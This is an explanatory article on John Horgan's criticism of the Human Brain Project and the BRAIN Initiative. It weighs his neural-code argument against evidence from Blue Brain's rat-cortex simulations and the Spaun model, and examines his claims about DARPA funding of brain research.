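# John Horgan's critique of the Human Brain Project and brain-simulation promises

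## What did the brain projects promise, and who was John Horgan to doubt them?

The Human Brain Project (HBP) was a European research programme that ran from 2013 to 2023. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), conceived and initially led it. Its best-known aim was whole-brain simulation, a computer model that reproduces the activity of an entire brain from its cells and connections. In April 2013, a few months after the European Union chose Markram's proposal, the United States announced its own brain programme, the BRAIN Initiative. The American science writer John Horgan criticized both. He had argued since 2010 that Markram's promises were hype because nobody knew how brains encode information, and he thought the American plan was premature for the same reason.

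Horgan is a journalist who has never run a laboratory. He was a staff writer at Scientific American from 1986 to 1997, later directed the Center for Science Writings at the Stevens Institute of Technology, and published most of his attacks on the brain projects in his Cross-Check column. *The End of Science* (1996) made him notorious for arguing that many sciences were nearing their limits. *The Undiscovered Mind* (1999) turned to the brain, which according to its subtitle "defies replication, medication, and explanation". He also wrote against the Singularity, the predicted moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence, which in many versions is followed by the uploading of minds. He was an experienced sceptic when he came to Markram's project, but he was willing to change his mind. In *Changing My Mind About the Mind-Body Problem* (2008), Horgan wrote that he had stopped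 believing the problem of how matter makes mind was insoluble. He was now "cautiously optimistic" that within a few decades scientists would crack the neural code, his term for the unknown rules that turn neural activity into perceptions, memories and decisions.

### Neurons, synapses, spikes and how to simulate them

A neuron is a nerve cell that collects signals through branches called dendrites and sends its own signal out along a fibre called an axon. The axon of one neuron meets a dendrite of another at a synapse, a narrow gap that chemical messengers cross. Most neurons signal by spikes, which Horgan's *The Singularity and the Neural Code* (2016) describes as electrical pulses of about a tenth of a volt, each lasting about a millisecond. A spike that reaches a synapse releases chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire a spike itself. Horgan says the human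 brain has about 100 billion neurons. Stefan Theil, writing in Scientific American in 2015, said the brain Markram meant to simulate has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses.

To simulate a neuron is to calculate its voltage from moment to moment. The cell's membrane contains ion channels, proteins that open and close to let electrically charged atoms through. A modeller cuts the branching cell into short compartments and gives each one an equation of the kind that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out in Cambridge around 1950:

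C · dV/dt = I − Σ g · (V − E)

V is the voltage across the membrane, C is the membrane's capacity to hold charge, and I is the current arriving from neighbouring compartments and synapses. Each term in the sum is the current through one type of channel, where g depends on how many of those channels are open and E is the voltage at which that current would stop. The computer adds up the currents, calculates the voltage a fraction of a millisecond later, and repeats the process. When the voltage rises sharply, the model neuron has fired, and the program passes the effect on through the cell's synapses.

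The mathematics is old and fairly compact. The work is in measuring how many channels of each type sit where and which cells connect to which, and in the computing. In *Out of the Blue*, a long report for Seed magazine, Lehrer (2008) wrote that each of Markram's model neurons had about 400 compartments. Markram estimated that each neuron would need the computing power of one laptop. Bottom-up simulation means building a model in this way, from measured details and without first having a theory of what the circuit does.

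### Blue Brain, 2005 to 2009

Markram tried the method first on rats. He was highly regarded as an experimenter, above all for showing that the strength of a synapse changes with the relative timing of spikes on its two sides. By the mid-1990s he had decided that more experiments of that sort would never explain the brain unless someone combined them in one model. According to Waldrop, in *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism* (Nature, February 2012), EPFL's president, Patrick Aebischer, was glad of "an excuse to buy a Blue Gene", IBM's new supercomputer. IBM wanted a showcase for the machine. The two institutions signed an agreement in 2005, and the Blue Brain Project began.

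The project set out to model a neocortical column from a two-week-old rat, a cylinder of cortex two millimetres long and half a millimetre across. The team had data from about 20,000 experiments, but the published measurements of ion channels contradicted one another so badly that the first simulations produced, in Markram's word, "crap". The researchers therefore measured the channels again, using hamster cells engineered to carry one channel type each and a robot that recorded from them around the clock. By the end of 2005 they had a model of a single neuron, and by 2008 they had joined about 10,000 of them into a column with, by Lehrer's count, some 30 million synapses. When they fed it electrical pulses like those in a living rat's brain, groups of model neurons began to fire in synchrony without further instruction.

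This was a real technical feat. In *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt in Scientific American, Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist who studies the brain's wiring, credited Markram for the realism of the individual neurons. But the simulation had a major gap, because nobody had a connectome of the cortex, a map of the connections between its neurons. The team had to let synapses form with a certain probability wherever the branches of two model neurons touched, and researchers had already found real circuits that break this rule.

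Markram's forecasts grew bolder as work on the column progressed. In 2006 he told an audience at Boston University that the project would probably "outlive all of us". Two years later he told Lehrer that a complete rat brain should follow within two years, and that he would then install it in a robotic rat to see whether it bumped into walls. He said a human brain on a single machine might take ten years or less. "What is holding us back now are the computers," he said. He estimated that the electricity for a human-scale simulation would cost about $3 billion a year at 2008 prices, so he was counting on chips to keep improving exponentially. Horgan later disputed that computers were the obstacle, since he thought the missing ingredient was knowledge.

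### The ten-year promise

The forecast became famous in July 2009, when Markram spoke at the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford. *A brain in a supercomputer* (Markram, 2009), the transcript of the talk, opens with the mission of building "a detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain". Markram gave three reasons for it: people needed to understand the brain to get along with one another, science could not go on experimenting on animals forever, and two billion people suffered from mental disorders that doctors treated largely by trial and error. He closed by saying he hoped he had partly convinced his listeners that "it is not impossible to build a brain", and added, "We can do it within 10 years." If the team succeeded, he said, it would send TED "a hologram to talk to you" in ten years.

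Horgan's quotation shortens and joins the two sentences and adds the word "human", which is harmless given how the talk began. The "if" qualifies only the promise of a hologram, not the claim about ten years. In June 2012 the summary printed with Markram's article for Scientific American (2012) still gave 2020 as the year by which digital brains might represent even the whole brain, so the claim was not a slip of the tongue on stage.

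Later in 2009, Markram inadvertently raised the question of what would count as successfully simulating a brain. Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's brain, built from far simpler neurons than Blue Brain's, and Markram wrote to IBM's chief technology officer, copying reporters, to call it a scam. Seung thought the letter also cast doubt on Markram's own project. Anyone can solve many equations and call the result a brain, and Blue Brain had no agreed measure of success other than a finished simulation. Horgan's first post on the subject, in May 2010, emphasized the same dispute.

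### The meeting in Bern

Specialists had a chance to question Markram on 20 January 2012, at a Swiss Academy of Sciences meeting in Bern on large-scale computer modelling in neuroscience. By then the HBP was one of six finalists for a European grant. Blue Brain had grown to 100 connected columns, or roughly a million neurons, still far short of the whole rat brain forecast in 2008.

Waldrop describes a day that felt like a tribunal. Many of the critics built models of neurons themselves, usually simple ones, to study functions such as recognising patterns. They feared that Markram's model would be so detailed that it would be no easier to understand than a brain. Kevan Martin, co-director of the Institute for Neuroinformatics in Zurich, pointed out that the simulated column had no input from sense organs and no output to the rest of the brain, and did almost nothing of interest. He could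 not imagine researchers collecting such detailed data from more than a few regions of a rodent's brain within a decade. Rodney Douglas, the institute's other director, had taught Markram in Cape Town. He accepted that visionaries are sometimes necessary, "but what if they're passionately wrong?" He worried about staking €1 billion on one man's quest.

Markram replied that neuroscientists were publishing 60,000 papers a year, each on a narrow topic, and had no other plan for integrating them. He said his team updated the model weekly and could fill its gaps as new data came in. He argued that modellers who leave out biological detail can never be sure that their model's behaviour has anything to do with the brain's. He also denied having sought hype and said he had never claimed the project would replace animal experiments. He did not explicitly make that claim in his TED talk, but he did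 say that such experiments could not continue forever, and the audience might understandably have inferred that the project would replace them.

People who modelled neurons for a living shared many of Horgan's doubts. One researcher at the Zurich institute feared that in ten years politicians would say "But you promised!" These critics did have a financial interest, since Switzerland would have to pay part of the bill and their own grants might shrink. The year before, a review panel that included two outspoken sceptics had also examined Blue Brain closely, after which the board overseeing the Swiss federal institutes endorsed the project and asked parliament for 75 million francs.

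### Brussels and Washington, 2013

On 28 January 2013 the European Commission backed Markram, naming the HBP one of two winners of its "flagship" competition. The other was a programme on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick. Each was to receive €1 billion over ten years. Abbott (2013), in *Billion-euro brain simulation and graphene projects win European funds*, explained that the Commission would provide only half of the money and the participants would have to find the rest. The funding in hand was €54 million for the first 30 months. Horgan, like much of the press, mistook the headline figure for the EU's own commitment when he wrote that it would "sink more than $1 billion" into the project.

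The official aims were also more guarded than the TED talk. In its press release, *Graphene and Human Brain Project win largest research excellence award in history* (2013), the Commission promised "the world's largest experimental facility" for developing the most detailed model of the brain. Researchers at 87 institutions would use simulation to gather experimental data and find the gaps in it. Doctors would get better diagnosis and simulated drug trials, and engineers would get computers modelled on the brain. The release gives no date for a finished human brain and does not mention a hologram.

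The American programme grew out of a different idea, the Brain Activity Map, which a group of scientists proposed in 2012. *What's Wrong with the Brain Activity Map Proposal*, in Scientific American, quoted their aim to "record every action potential from every neuron" (an action potential is a spike). No existing instrument could do that, so they first had to invent new ones. The Los Angeles Times, in *Why are 600 brain scientists protesting a huge brain research study?* (2014), reported that the original timetable allowed ten years to image the whole brain of a fruit fly and fifteen for a mouse, with primates to follow.

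President Obama launched the BRAIN Initiative (Brain Research through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies) on 2 April 2013. The White House's *Fact Sheet* of that day is mostly about tools for recording from many more brain cells at much higher speed. The first year's budget was about $100 million, whereas newspapers had led Horgan to expect $3 billion over the life of the programme. The largest share was to come from DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds speculative technology. One of the private partners, the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle, had already begun a ten-year project with the stated aim of understanding the neural code.

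Horgan published his main attack shortly before the launch. In *Do Big New Brain Projects Make Sense...?* he described the HBP as an attempt to build a massive computer simulation of the brain and the Brain Activity Map as "a similar project". The comparison was understandable, since the New York Times article he was working from, Requarth's *Bringing a Virtual Brain to Life* (2013), called the American idea "equally ambitious", and politicians on both sides of the Atlantic were promoting brain research as a route to new treatments for disease. But it blurs a difference that matters for his argument. Markram proposed to build a brain and learn how it works from the result, so a missing theory threatened the whole plan. The Americans proposed to build instruments because they did not know how neural circuits work. *Big Neuroscience*, another Scientific American piece of the time, observed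 that the Brain Activity Map could miss its grandest goal and still count as a success if the tools were good. The lack of a known neural code is a much weaker objection to the American project, and may even be a reason to fund it.

### Horgan's writings on the subject, 2004 to 2018

- October 2004: *The Myth of Mind Control*, a cover story for Discover, with an early definition of the neural code.
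- October 2005: *The Forgotten Era of Brain Chips*, in Scientific American, on José Delgado, a pioneer of electrical brain stimulation.
- June 2008: *The Consciousness Conundrum*, in IEEE Spectrum, against the Singularity.
- 2009: "Science Cult", a shorter essay on the same theme.
- May 2010: *Artificial brains are imminent...not!*, his first post against Markram's ten-year promise. The blog New Savanna was already discussing it on 23 May.
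- Late March 2013: *Do Big New Brain Projects Make Sense...?*, which followed the New York Times article of 18 March and preceded Obama's announcement.
- April 2013: *Two More Reasons Why Big Brain Projects Are Premature*, written just after the announcement.
- 22 May 2013: *Why You Should Care about Pentagon Funding of Obama's BRAIN Initiative*.
- March 2016: *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, an updated version of the 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum.
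- 2018: *Mind-Body Problems*, a book that Horgan published himself and posted online.

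## Why did Horgan think a brain could not yet be simulated?

Horgan's argument begins with the neural code. If nobody knows which physical events in a brain carry its information, a modeller cannot tell which of them to include in a simulation. Testing the model might expose a bad choice, but only if the model did some of the things brains do, and Markram's could not see, hear, remember or decide. Horgan set this out in his May 2010 post for Scientific American, where he wrote that prophecies of artificial brains might come true someday, "but there is no reason to believe them now". He repeated the argument three years later in *Do Big New Brain Projects Make Sense...?*.

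### Candidates for the neural code

The oldest candidate for the neural code is the rate code. In the 1920s, the British physiologist Edgar Adrian found that touch-sensitive neurons fired faster when he pressed harder on them. Researchers have since found rate codes in many animals, including humans. Horgan thought this was a crude way to send information, like talking only by humming at different pitches.

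A temporal code uses the exact timing of spikes as well as their number. Horgan's example amounts to dividing a moment into six slots and writing 1 for each slot with a spike and 0 for each without. The sequences 010101 and 100011 both contain three spikes, so they are the same message under a rate code but can mean different things under a temporal code. A spike count over six slots can take seven values, from zero to six, and so carries at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. The exact pattern can take 2⁶ = 64 values, and so carries up to 6 bits. Twenty of those patterns contain three spikes, and a rate code cannot distinguish between them.

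Timing matters even more when spikes are rare. In *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, Horgan says that neurons in the prefrontal cortex and other regions involved in decisions tend to fire only once or twice a second, and that some neuroscientists suspect temporal codes dominate there. If a neuron fires exactly once in a second, its spike count carries no information, but a receiving cell that could distinguish 100 possible moments would get at most 6.6 bits from the spike's timing. It would get much less if the timing were jittery or if it could not detect such fine differences.

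Population codes depend on the joint activity of many neurons. Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed in 1990 that groups of neurons firing in step, about 40 times a second, play a key role in consciousness. Gerald Edelman thought that large populations of neurons compete to match a stimulus. By contrast, Koch and the neurosurgeon Itzhak Fried later found single neurons in epilepsy patients that responded to pictures of particular people, such as Bill Clinton. Research on artificial cochleas suggests a further complication, that brains may devise new codes for unfamiliar signals.

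Horgan concluded that neuroscientists "still have no idea what the neural code is". This is too strong, since by his own account the rate code is well established for some neurons. They lack a general theory, and Koch told him there might not be one, because the codes for hearing and smell already seem to differ. This weakens Horgan's argument, because if there is no single code, it makes little sense to wait for it before building models. Koch was also more hopeful than Horgan's summary suggests. In *Christof Koch on Free Will*, a Scientific American interview, he was asked whether scientists would ever crack the code. He replied "Of course", and pointed out that they could already infer from a brain scan, with reasonable success, which video a person was watching.

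### How many operations a second?

Singularity enthusiasts argued that computers would soon overtake brains because they would perform more operations per second. They estimated the brain's rate by multiplying its number of synapses by the number of spikes each one handles per second. In 2010, Horgan did this calculation assuming one spike per second and got "at least one quadrillion" operations, or 10¹⁵. In 2013, he assumed ten spikes per second and got the same answer. In 2016, he assumed a quadrillion synapses and ten spikes per second and got 10¹⁶.

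The 2010 and 2013 figures match only if the synapse count used for 2013 is a tenth of the one used for 2010. "At least" allows for the discrepancy, but the number is clearly uncertain. Theil put the synapses at 100 trillion, and *Why Brain-Mapping Efforts Matter*, also in Scientific American, gives 150 trillion, both far below Horgan's quadrillion.

| Synapses assumed | Operations at 1 spike per second | Operations at 10 spikes per second |
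|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁶ |

The lower firing rate is probably more accurate for the cortex. Horgan himself gives one or two spikes a second for the prefrontal cortex, and in Markram's later model of rat cortex, the excitatory neurons, which are the majority, fired about once a second.

Horgan's main objection was that counting spikes at synapses may be the wrong way to measure the brain's computation. He cited the British neurobiologist Steven Rose, who suspects that brains also process information through genes, hormones and other mechanisms at scales above and below the neuron. If Rose is right, the brain's true number of operations per second could be many orders of magnitude higher. According to *Supercomputer Simulates Rat Brain Fragment*, a 2015 news report in Scientific American, Markram's Blue Brain model of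 a speck of rat cortex runs a billion calculations every 25 microseconds, or 40 trillion a second. Horgan's method, applied to the speck's 37 million synapses at two spikes per second each, would give only 74 million operations a second, less than 1/500,000 of the model's rate. Part of the gap comes from calculating voltages in tiny time steps. For the rest, either the spike count misses most of what neurons compute, or the model calculates a great deal that does not matter to the brain's function.

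Rose also imagined a "cerebroscope" that records everything happening in his brain as he watches a red bus. He argued that it could not reveal what he felt, because his response depends on his whole history, including nearly being hit by a bus as a child. Horgan inferred that nobody could extract a mind from a brain and move it to a computer. This is an argument against reading or uploading a particular person's mind, but it has little force against simulating a working brain, which need not have anyone's memories.

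### What to include and what to leave out

The best reply to Horgan is that a modeller may not need the neural code. *What's Wrong with the Brain Activity Map Proposal* argued that a circuit's connections and the physiology of its cells determine how it behaves, so anyone who knew both, and the circuit's inputs, could in principle work out every spike. Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues (2019) go further and treat simulation as a route to understanding. They argue that describing which stimuli make a neuron respond offers little insight into how a network produces that response, and that to explain it, researchers have to model the neurons and their connections explicitly.

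To simulate a brain, researchers have to know which of its features matter and which can be ignored, and this part of Horgan's argument still holds. A critic of the Brain Activity Map also complained that the Europeans lacked the circuit data and physiology they needed. Seung gave an example in his Scientific American excerpt. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons and researchers had long known its connectome, yet nobody had come close to simulating its whole nervous system. They lacked good models of its neurons, most of which do not spike, and the connectome did not show which synapses excite and which inhibit.

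Seung was less pessimistic than Horgan about the variety of neurons. If neurons fall into a limited number of types, and cells of one type behave alike, a modeller needs only one good model per type. He worried more that a brain grows and removes connections as it learns, and that chemicals leak from one synapse and affect distant cells. The worm shows that missing measurements can defeat a simulation, but Horgan was right that there was no agreed way to decide which measurements to make.

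### Planes that cannot fly

Horgan compared the simulations to the plastic brains that neuroscientists keep on their desks, which have the right parts and roughly the right colour. He also wrote that "'brains' that can't think are like 'planes' that can't fly," referring to the "planes" that Melanesian cargo cults built from palm fronds, coral and coconut shells after Japanese and American troops occupied their islands in the Second World War. The builders copied what they had seen without knowing what made a plane fly.

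Seung put a sharper version of this objection to Noah Hutton, a film-maker who followed Blue Brain for ten years. In *The Fading Dream of the Computer Brain*, an essay for Scientific American, Hutton recalls Seung asking him about the simulated activity he had seen on screen. If it had looked different, Seung asked, "how would you know that that was wrong or right?" Hutton admitted that he wouldn't. He later asked a junior scientist at Blue Brain how she would find the right kind of variability for a simulated organism, and she answered that "we can never know".

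The cargo-cult comparison sets the wrong standard. A slice of living rat cortex in a dish cannot think either, yet neuroscientists learn a lot from such slices. A simulated slice would be useful if it behaved like a real one. Seung's question is therefore better, and Blue Brain offered a partial answer in 2015.

### The rat-cortex model of 2015

Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, modelled about 31,000 neurons in 0.29 cubic millimetres of cortex from a two-week-old rat. They had recorded from and stained more than 14,000 real neurons and reconstructed the shapes of 1,009 of them. From these they defined 55 types by shape and 207 by shape and electrical behaviour together. An algorithm placed synapses where the branches of model neurons came close, then pruned them until their density matched measurements in real tissue,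 which left about 8 million connections.

In 2010 Horgan, echoing the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski, had complained that the signals in brain simulations looked like those of a brain asleep or in a seizure. The new model also fired in slow synchronized bursts at first, when the calcium level in the surrounding fluid was set to what experimenters normally use for brain slices. Calcium affects how readily a spike releases chemicals at a synapse. When the team lowered the calcium towards the level in a living brain, the bursts gave way to irregular firing. They then lowered the calcium around real slices and saw the same change, as the model had predicted.

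The team next compared the model with published recordings from living animals, without adjusting its parameters to fit them, which they called a "zero tweak" policy. In one test they sent a pulse through 60 simulated input fibres to imitate the flick of a whisker. As in anaesthetized rats, most responses came within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and inhibitory cells generally responded first. The model also reproduced groups of three neurons that fire in a precise order, and the division of neurons into "choristers", which fire in time with the neurons around them, and "soloists", which do not.

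Too few model neurons reduced their firing after the whisker flick, and there seemed to be too many choristers. The model also lacked the slow alternation between active and quiet states found in living cortex. These mismatches help to answer Seung, because researchers can recognize a wrong pattern of activity wherever they have a measurement to compare it with.

The successes are less impressive than "zero tweak" makes them sound. The team chose studies it could feasibly imitate, and ran the tests with calcium near the level at which the model switches from synchronized to irregular firing. That level was around 1.25 millimolar, while reported values for living brains are mostly 0.9 to 1.1. At 1.0 millimolar, the ordered triplets disappeared. Markram and colleagues present this as a discovery about the conditions under which real cortex operates, but a sceptic could say that calcium was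 the one parameter they tuned.

EPFL's *A major proof of concept for brain simulation* (2015) welcomed the result as a first step towards simulating the brain. Outsiders were less enthusiastic, and Chris Eliasmith, a theoretical neuroscientist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, told Scientific American that the model's complexity "far outstrips the simplicity of what is being captured". Bownds (2015), in *Hoopla over a bit of rat brain*, called a static reconstruction a waste of money because real wiring keeps changing. The model did leave out plasticity, along with glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and the chemicals that modulate whole circuits. NeuroBanter's *A first draft of a digital brain* (2015) praised a "Herculean effort" but considered it too early to judge the result.

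*Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity* used a later version of the model, with 211,712 neurons. These neurons still lacked most of their synapses, because those come from parts of the brain outside the model. To make up for the missing input, the researchers injected random noise into every cell. They set its strength by a method from Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, so that the network fired at realistic rates and responded realistically to whisker stimulation. Those two features therefore can't count as independent evidence that the model is right.

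The 2015 paper refutes Horgan's claim that there was "no way of telling" whether such simulations capture essential features of brains, if "features" means patterns of firing. It doesn't show that the patterns serve any function. The closest evidence is an experiment in which some model neurons responded differently to inputs 150 micrometres apart, and the timing of their first spike distinguished the inputs much better than the number of spikes did. The researchers were using a simulation to compare a temporal code with a rate code before anyone had settled which one the cortex uses. But they were reading the spikes themselves, and nothing in the model used the difference to make a decision.

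### Spaun, a model that does something

A model that did make decisions already existed. Eliasmith (2012), in *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain*, described Spaun, which he and six colleagues had built from 2.5 million simplified spiking neurons. It receives images of 28 by 28 pixels and answers by drawing with a simulated arm. Without any change to the model between tasks, Spaun can:

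- copy a handwritten digit in the same style
- recognize a digit
- learn which of three choices pays best
- repeat a list
- count
- answer questions about a list
- complete a pattern of symbols from a few examples
- solve simple puzzles like those in an intelligence test

Spaun recognized 94% of unfamiliar handwritten digits, against about 98% for people. It scored 88% on the puzzles, after an adjustment to make the tests comparable, against an average of 89% for people. Like people, it remembered the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. In *Simulated brain mimics human quirks*, the computational neuroscientist Christian Machens told Science News that Spaun stood out from other attempts because it actually does something.

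Horgan's 2013 post does not mention Spaun, which had appeared four months earlier. Spaun passes the test that he said Markram's work failed, but its designers had to supply their own neural code. They assumed that the brain compresses information into patterns of firing called "semantic pointers", and calculated most of the connection strengths so that the neurons would process these patterns correctly. Spaun's success shows that such a code could support the eight tasks, but it does not show that human brains use it. Eliasmith also listed serious limits. Spaun cannot learn a completely new task or move its eye, it knows little beyond the digits 0 to 9, and it lacks many brain areas.

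Horgan judged whether a model had captured the essentials by its cognitive performance. Spaun is evidence that performance alone cannot settle this, because a model can do the same task by a different method. A convincing simulation would need to both behave like a brain and match measurements of its cells, and neither Spaun nor the rat-cortex model came close to doing both.

### The comparison with the Human Genome Project

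Supporters of the big brain projects often cited the Human Genome Project. Horgan objected that biologists had worked out the genetic code, the rules by which DNA sequences specify proteins, decades before that project began, while neuroscientists had no equivalent. Even with that knowledge, he said, the Genome Project had produced no significant medical breakthroughs in the ten years since its completion. When readers protested, he added that European officials had approved one gene therapy, for a disorder affecting about one person in a million, and that the United States had approved none for commercial sale.

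That last claim was soon out of date. The US Food and Drug Administration approved Luxturna for an inherited form of blindness in 2017, and in 2023 it approved Casgevy, which treats sickle-cell disease by editing a patient's own blood stem cells. Horgan had mistaken a delay for something closer to failure, although the promised cures for common diseases such as Alzheimer's are harder to achieve than treatments for rare disorders caused by a single gene.

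His point about the genetic code is also weaker than it looks. Sequencing DNA means finding the order of its chemical letters, and a machine can do that without any information about which proteins they specify. Biologists needed the code to interpret the results. Similarly, neuroscientists could record spikes or map connections first, then look for the code in the data. This argument supports the American project better than Markram's.

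### Markram's reply and the cat brain

Markram answered Horgan in the comments under the 2013 post. He called Horgan's views "nonsense" and "mind-boggling", urged the critics to "elevate your discussion a little", and described the HBP as "probably the most rigorously reviewed proposal in the history of grants". In a second postscript, Horgan wrote that he might have suspected an imposter of trying to make Markram look bad if he had not known Markram's history. He found it mind-boggling that the EU had entrusted the project to someone with "so little credibility". As Horgan reports it, Markram's comment did not address the neural code, and Horgan's reply was mostly about Markram's character.

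He was referring to the 2009 quarrel with Dharmendra Modha of IBM. According to IEET's *IBM Moves Closer to Creating Computer Based on Insights from the Brain*, IBM had announced a simulation with 1 billion spiking neurons and 10 trillion synapses that exceeded "the scale of a cat cortex". IBM did not claim to have simulated a cat's brain. Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM's Cat Brain Simulation* (2009) reported that Markram called the work a "hoax and a PR stunt" and said it did not reach even the level of an ant's brain. He said his own team could immediately do the same by loading simple points into a big computer, but that doing so would be a waste of time.

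Markram attacked Modha's simulation for using cruder neurons than his own. Horgan's verdict in 2010 was "Talk about the pot calling the kettle black", since Markram had promised only months before to simulate a brain within ten years. But in making this criticism, Markram conceded that size and computing power do not make a simulation brain-like. Horgan doubted Markram's view that biological detail would.

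### Is ignorance a reason to wait?

Other readers made the better objection that if neuroscientists understand so little, that is a reason to fund large projects in which they share data and agree on methods. Koch had made a similar case to Horgan in 2012, saying that some 10,000 laboratories were heading in different directions and that neurophysiologists would rather use each other's toothbrushes than each other's data. But Koch did not expect quick success either, and compared expecting to understand even a mouse's brain within a decade to expecting the rapture.

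Horgan put the objection to Donald Stein, a neuroscientist at Emory University and a critic of the American plan, and printed his answer in *Two More Reasons Why Big Brain Projects Are Premature*. Stein agreed that big projects can work, since one had won the Second World War, but he objected to the concept behind this one. He said that mapping circuits in order to assign functions to them was a nineteenth-century idea with better equipment, and that it ignored glia and the constant change at every level of the brain. In his words, "The technology should follow the concept(s) and not the other way around." Stein may be right about glia, but better instruments could also show that he is right, so his answer is a reason to broaden the project rather than postpone it.

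Gary Stix, Horgan's colleague at Scientific American, openly disagreed with him. In *When It's Brains, It Pours ($$$$$)* he called the BRAIN Initiative "big science, but not too-big" and, unlike Horgan, distinguished it from the HBP. He expected no rapid cure for Alzheimer's disease but thought the new tools would be worth the money even if the mapping failed. Stix admitted that the project's backers were hyping it, but he didn't mind because hype had sold science to the public before. Horgan, who supported funding neuroscience, objected to the hype and said that because the research was so important "it should be marketed honestly".

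Horgan's last addition came from a paper that Stix had just written about, in which Katherine Button of the University of Bristol, John Ioannidis and five colleagues found that the average statistical power of neuroscience studies was very low. Power is the probability that a study will detect a real effect. Small studies often miss real effects and tend to overestimate those they detect, because only an unusually large result stands out from the noise. Horgan concluded that the big projects would spend heavily on ideas based on flimsy findings.

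The paper is a fair warning to anyone building a brain from published data, a problem Blue Brain had met when its ion-channel measurements contradicted each other. But larger studies with common methods are an obvious remedy for low power, and combining many results in one model can reveal which ones are wrong. Markram and colleagues found that the cell densities reported in a dozen earlier studies were all too low to account for the number of synapses in the tissue. When they counted the cells again, the new measurements agreed with the model.

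## Why did Horgan object to Pentagon money for brain research?

After two posts on whether the science behind the big brain projects was ready, Horgan wrote a third about their funding for Scientific American on 22 May 2013. He said he had "stupidly neglected" to mention that the BRAIN Initiative's biggest funder was the Pentagon, through DARPA. DARPA talked about healing wounded soldiers, but he suspected that it also wanted to enhance healthy ones.

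### Was DARPA the biggest funder?

Horgan put DARPA's contribution at $50 million, compared with $40 million from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, and $20 million from the National Science Foundation (NSF). His figures match the White House's plans for fiscal year 2014, published at the launch.

DARPA did not stay ahead of NIH for long. Live Science's *President's Budget Would Double Funding for BRAIN Initiative* reported that Obama requested more for NIH than for DARPA in 2015. The increase described in the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *President Obama's 2016 Budget Proposes Increased Funding for the BRAIN Initiative* suggests that Congress gave NIH only about $75 million that year, so DARPA may have kept a narrow lead. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development Funding* (2016) shows NIH far ahead in the 2017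 request.

| Fiscal year | DARPA | NIH | NSF | All agencies | DARPA's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $50m | $40m | $20m | $110m | 45% |
| 2015 | $80m | $100m | $20m | $200m | 40% |
| 2017 | $118m | $195m | $74m | $439m | 27% |

These figures are planned and requested amounts, not final spending. The 2017 total includes $9 million from the Department of Energy and $43 million from IARPA, the intelligence services' counterpart to DARPA. Counting IARPA's money as military would raise the military share to 37%.

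The gap then widened as NIH spending on the initiative rose from $260 million in 2017 to $400 million in 2018, according to *NIH Announces Fifth Round of BRAIN Initiative Awards for FY2018* (2019). The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* reports that funding peaked at $680 million in 2023 and fell to $321 million in 2025. Much of this rise and fall came from a temporary supplement that Congress created in 2016. The Transmitter reported that the supplement would rise from $91 million to $195 million in 2026, its last year.

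Horgan did not keep up with these changes. In April 2017 he told a conference that the Pentagon had provided "roughly half" of the initiative's funding, and he published the claim in *Will Neuroweapons, Micro-Drones and Other Killer Apps Really Make Us Safer?*. In the plans shown in the table, DARPA's share is a third.

DARPA's share of the initiative's funding also mattered less than Horgan implied. It did not put the Pentagon in charge of NIH grants, because each agency spent its own money on its own programmes and NIH had a separate group of scientists to set its goals. The military funded the field mainly outside the initiative. In the same talk, Horgan said the Defense Department had spent more than $350 million on cognitive neuroscience in 2011, seven times DARPA's first contribution to BRAIN.

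### What had changed in ten years?

By 2013, Horgan wrote, few prominent journalists still questioned DARPA's role in brain research. In Discover in 2004, he had described the alarm over "roborats", which DARPA-funded researchers in Brooklyn steered through an obstacle course by stimulating their brains. The Economist warned that neurotechnology might be close to "overturning the essential nature of humanity", and William Safire of the New York Times feared that some organization might hack into people's heads. The best critique Horgan had found by 2013 was by a blogger, the physician Peter Freed. However, Horgan did not count articles, and a remote-controlled rat attracts press coverage more easily than a budget item does. Interest also revived later, with long articles on military brain implants in The Atlantic and The New Yorker.

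Horgan had better evidence that neuroscientists were seeking military money more openly. In his 2010 piece for Scientific American, *Neuroscientists don't believe in souls*, he recalled that researchers had once seemed embarrassed by their dealings with the Pentagon. Now a committee of fifteen had put their names to the National Research Council's *Opportunities in Neuroscience for Future Army Applications* (2009). Floyd Bloom, a former editor-in-chief of Science, chaired the committee, and the well-known neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga was a member. Horgan called the report an "unabashed pitch for militarizing brain research", and in 2013 he said it advised researchers on how to get military funding.

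The Army commissioned the study and asked for an emphasis on nonmedical uses, and the committee addressed its 17 recommendations to the Army. Most concern training, decision-making, fatigue, sleep and stress. The committee gave high priority to a helmet that would pick up brain waves through the scalp and use them to control machines, but it put direct brain-computer links on a list of technologies to watch, ten to twenty years away.

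Horgan's most alarming quotation is about working with drug companies "to employ neuropharmaceuticals" to sustain or enhance soldiers' performance. It matches the wording of the National Academies' publicity for *Opportunities in Neuroscience*. The committee told the Army to weigh the risks and benefits before trying this. It also wanted research on delivering drugs to specific parts of the brain to focus on restoring injured soldiers to normal rather than enhancing healthy ones. Horgan was right about the openness, but he made the advice sound less cautious than it was.

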